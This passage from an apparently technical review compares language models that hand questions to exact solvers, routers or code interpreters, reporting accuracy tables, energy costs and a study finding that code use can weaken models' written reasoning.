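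Slow programs explain only part of this gap. When the researchers raised the time limit from 1 second to 10, average accuracy on the NP-complete problems (calculated slightly differently here) rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They conclude that faulty programs cause most of the failures. The small rise alone is weak evidence for this, since a search that needs a thousand times longer would fail at both limits. The failed test cases are stronger evidence. On NP-complete problems, 44% of the failures were crashes, 33% were wrong answers and 23% were time-outs. Nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, and some of the wrong answers came from rules of thumb that the models used in place of an exact method.

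The reference programs could solve all the test inputs. On larger inputs, time-outs would presumably cause more of the failures, because an exact search takes longer as the input grows, even when the program is correct.

### Choosing what to delegate

A hybrid system needs a way to decide which questions the exact program should handle. In most of the systems described so far, the language model decides. Sadhu and colleagues moved this decision out of the model. They used Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small, cheap computer without a graphics processor.

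Their *router* replaces each word or symbol in a question with one of 12 labels, such as "number", "operator" or "name". For example, "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Small finite-state machines then read at most the first 15 labels and sort the question into one of four categories, which takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. Arithmetic, algebra and logic questions go to exact solvers, and only word problems go to the language model. A learning algorithm called L* built the machines by querying whether particular sequences of labels belong to a category. The language model answered many of these queries, and 40 labelled examples exposed mistakes in the machines.

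They compared the router with two other ways of using the same language model. In Program-of-Thought, the model writes a Python program for every question. The tool-calling agent can call the same exact solvers as the router, but the model chooses which one to call. The test had 25 questions in each category:

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
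| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program-of-Thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

The agent's scores show that access to an exact solver doesn't guarantee correct answers. On logic questions, the model often didn't call the logic engine, and on algebra questions it often wrote calls that the solver couldn't parse.

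The router leads Program-of-Thought by 26 percentage points, and 21 of them come from the logic questions. These questions use a few fixed sentence patterns, such as "All cats are animals", which Sadhu and colleagues wrote their logic engine to parse. The small model struggled to turn the same sentences into Python. On word problems, where the router has no exact solver, the two systems scored about the same.

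The test is also small, with only 100 questions, and its categories are easy to tell apart. All the logic questions came from one dataset and all the word problems from another, each with its own format. Hand-written pattern-matching rules also sorted every question correctly, and with them the system scored 99.0%. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect sorting reflects how well separated the categories are. Questions that people type themselves could be much harder to sort, for example one that mixes a story with an equation.

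Running time and energy use depended on how much the language model wrote. The exact solvers answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds, while a word problem took more than two minutes with the 512-token limit. At that limit, the router used about 50% more energy per question than Program-of-Thought. With the 30-token limit, it used about a third as much, but it got most word problems wrong.

Larger numbers shouldn't affect the router's decisions, because a number gets the same label however many digits it has. Questions with more words are a greater risk, because the router reads only the start of each question.

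For models that can write good programs, a router may add little. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested three models that used tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. When the models wrote scripts that called several tools, instead of requesting one call at a time, the success rate rose by 13.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and 19.3 for a Nemotron model. The 2.5-point gain for a Gemma model could be due to chance. Scripts also cut token use by 70% to 90%. Adding a router that first narrowed the list of tools gave no confirmed improvement over scripts alone.

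### Right answers with worse reasoning

Delegating work to an interpreter can raise a model's score while making its explanations less reliable. *From Proof to Program* calls this *tool-induced myopia*, a narrowing of the model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The study tested seven models with and without an interpreter on 1,000 competition problems, drawn from a set of 1,679 for which GPT-5 judged Python to be useful but not sufficient. The interpreter helped o4-mini most, raising its accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4%.

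To judge the reasoning separately from the answers, the researchers looked only at solutions with the right final answer and used three measures. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code, looking for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and chose the better one. GPT-5 also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. Finally, a smaller model trained to detect faulty steps rated each solution. The averages over the seven models were:

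| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Solutions the step-checking model rated correct | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With code, models made fewer arithmetic errors, but logical leaps, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common.

The average differences are modest, and two models went against the trend, with the solutions that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 wrote with code winning 50.9% and 58.6% of the comparisons. Counting missing steps can also penalise a valid solution that follows different steps from the reference. The gap in reasoning generally widened as models ran code more often, but harder problems may both require more runs and lead to worse explanations.

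One of the problems asks for every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, then ran a program that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for each starting number up to some limit. The program found sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that there were no others. This is correct, but the search can't rule out solutions above its limit.

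If the smallest number is n, the sum of the two products is at least 2n² + 6n + 2, and the third product is at most n² + 9n + 20. The two sides can be equal only if n is 6 or less, so a program can complete the proof by checking the first six values of n.

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an extra sentence in the prompt instructing the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The new solutions won 52.7% of comparisons against the model's usual solutions with code, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

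The second remedy was *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Both solutions in each pair reached the same results, but one explained its reasoning and the other was rewritten to rely on the program's output and skip steps. After this training, the model's solutions won 58.2% of comparisons with its usual solutions with code, and they left out fewer reference steps. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of only about six problems out of 1,000. The step-checking model rated 83.3% of the solutions correct, down from 85.9% before the training and below the 88.6% for solutions without code, so the training didn't repair every kind of reasoning error.

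The study didn't vary the size of the problems, so it doesn't show whether this failure gets worse as inputs grow. The risk is greatest when someone applies a rule to cases larger than the ones the program checked. A missing derivation matters much less to a user who needs only one number and can check it some other way.
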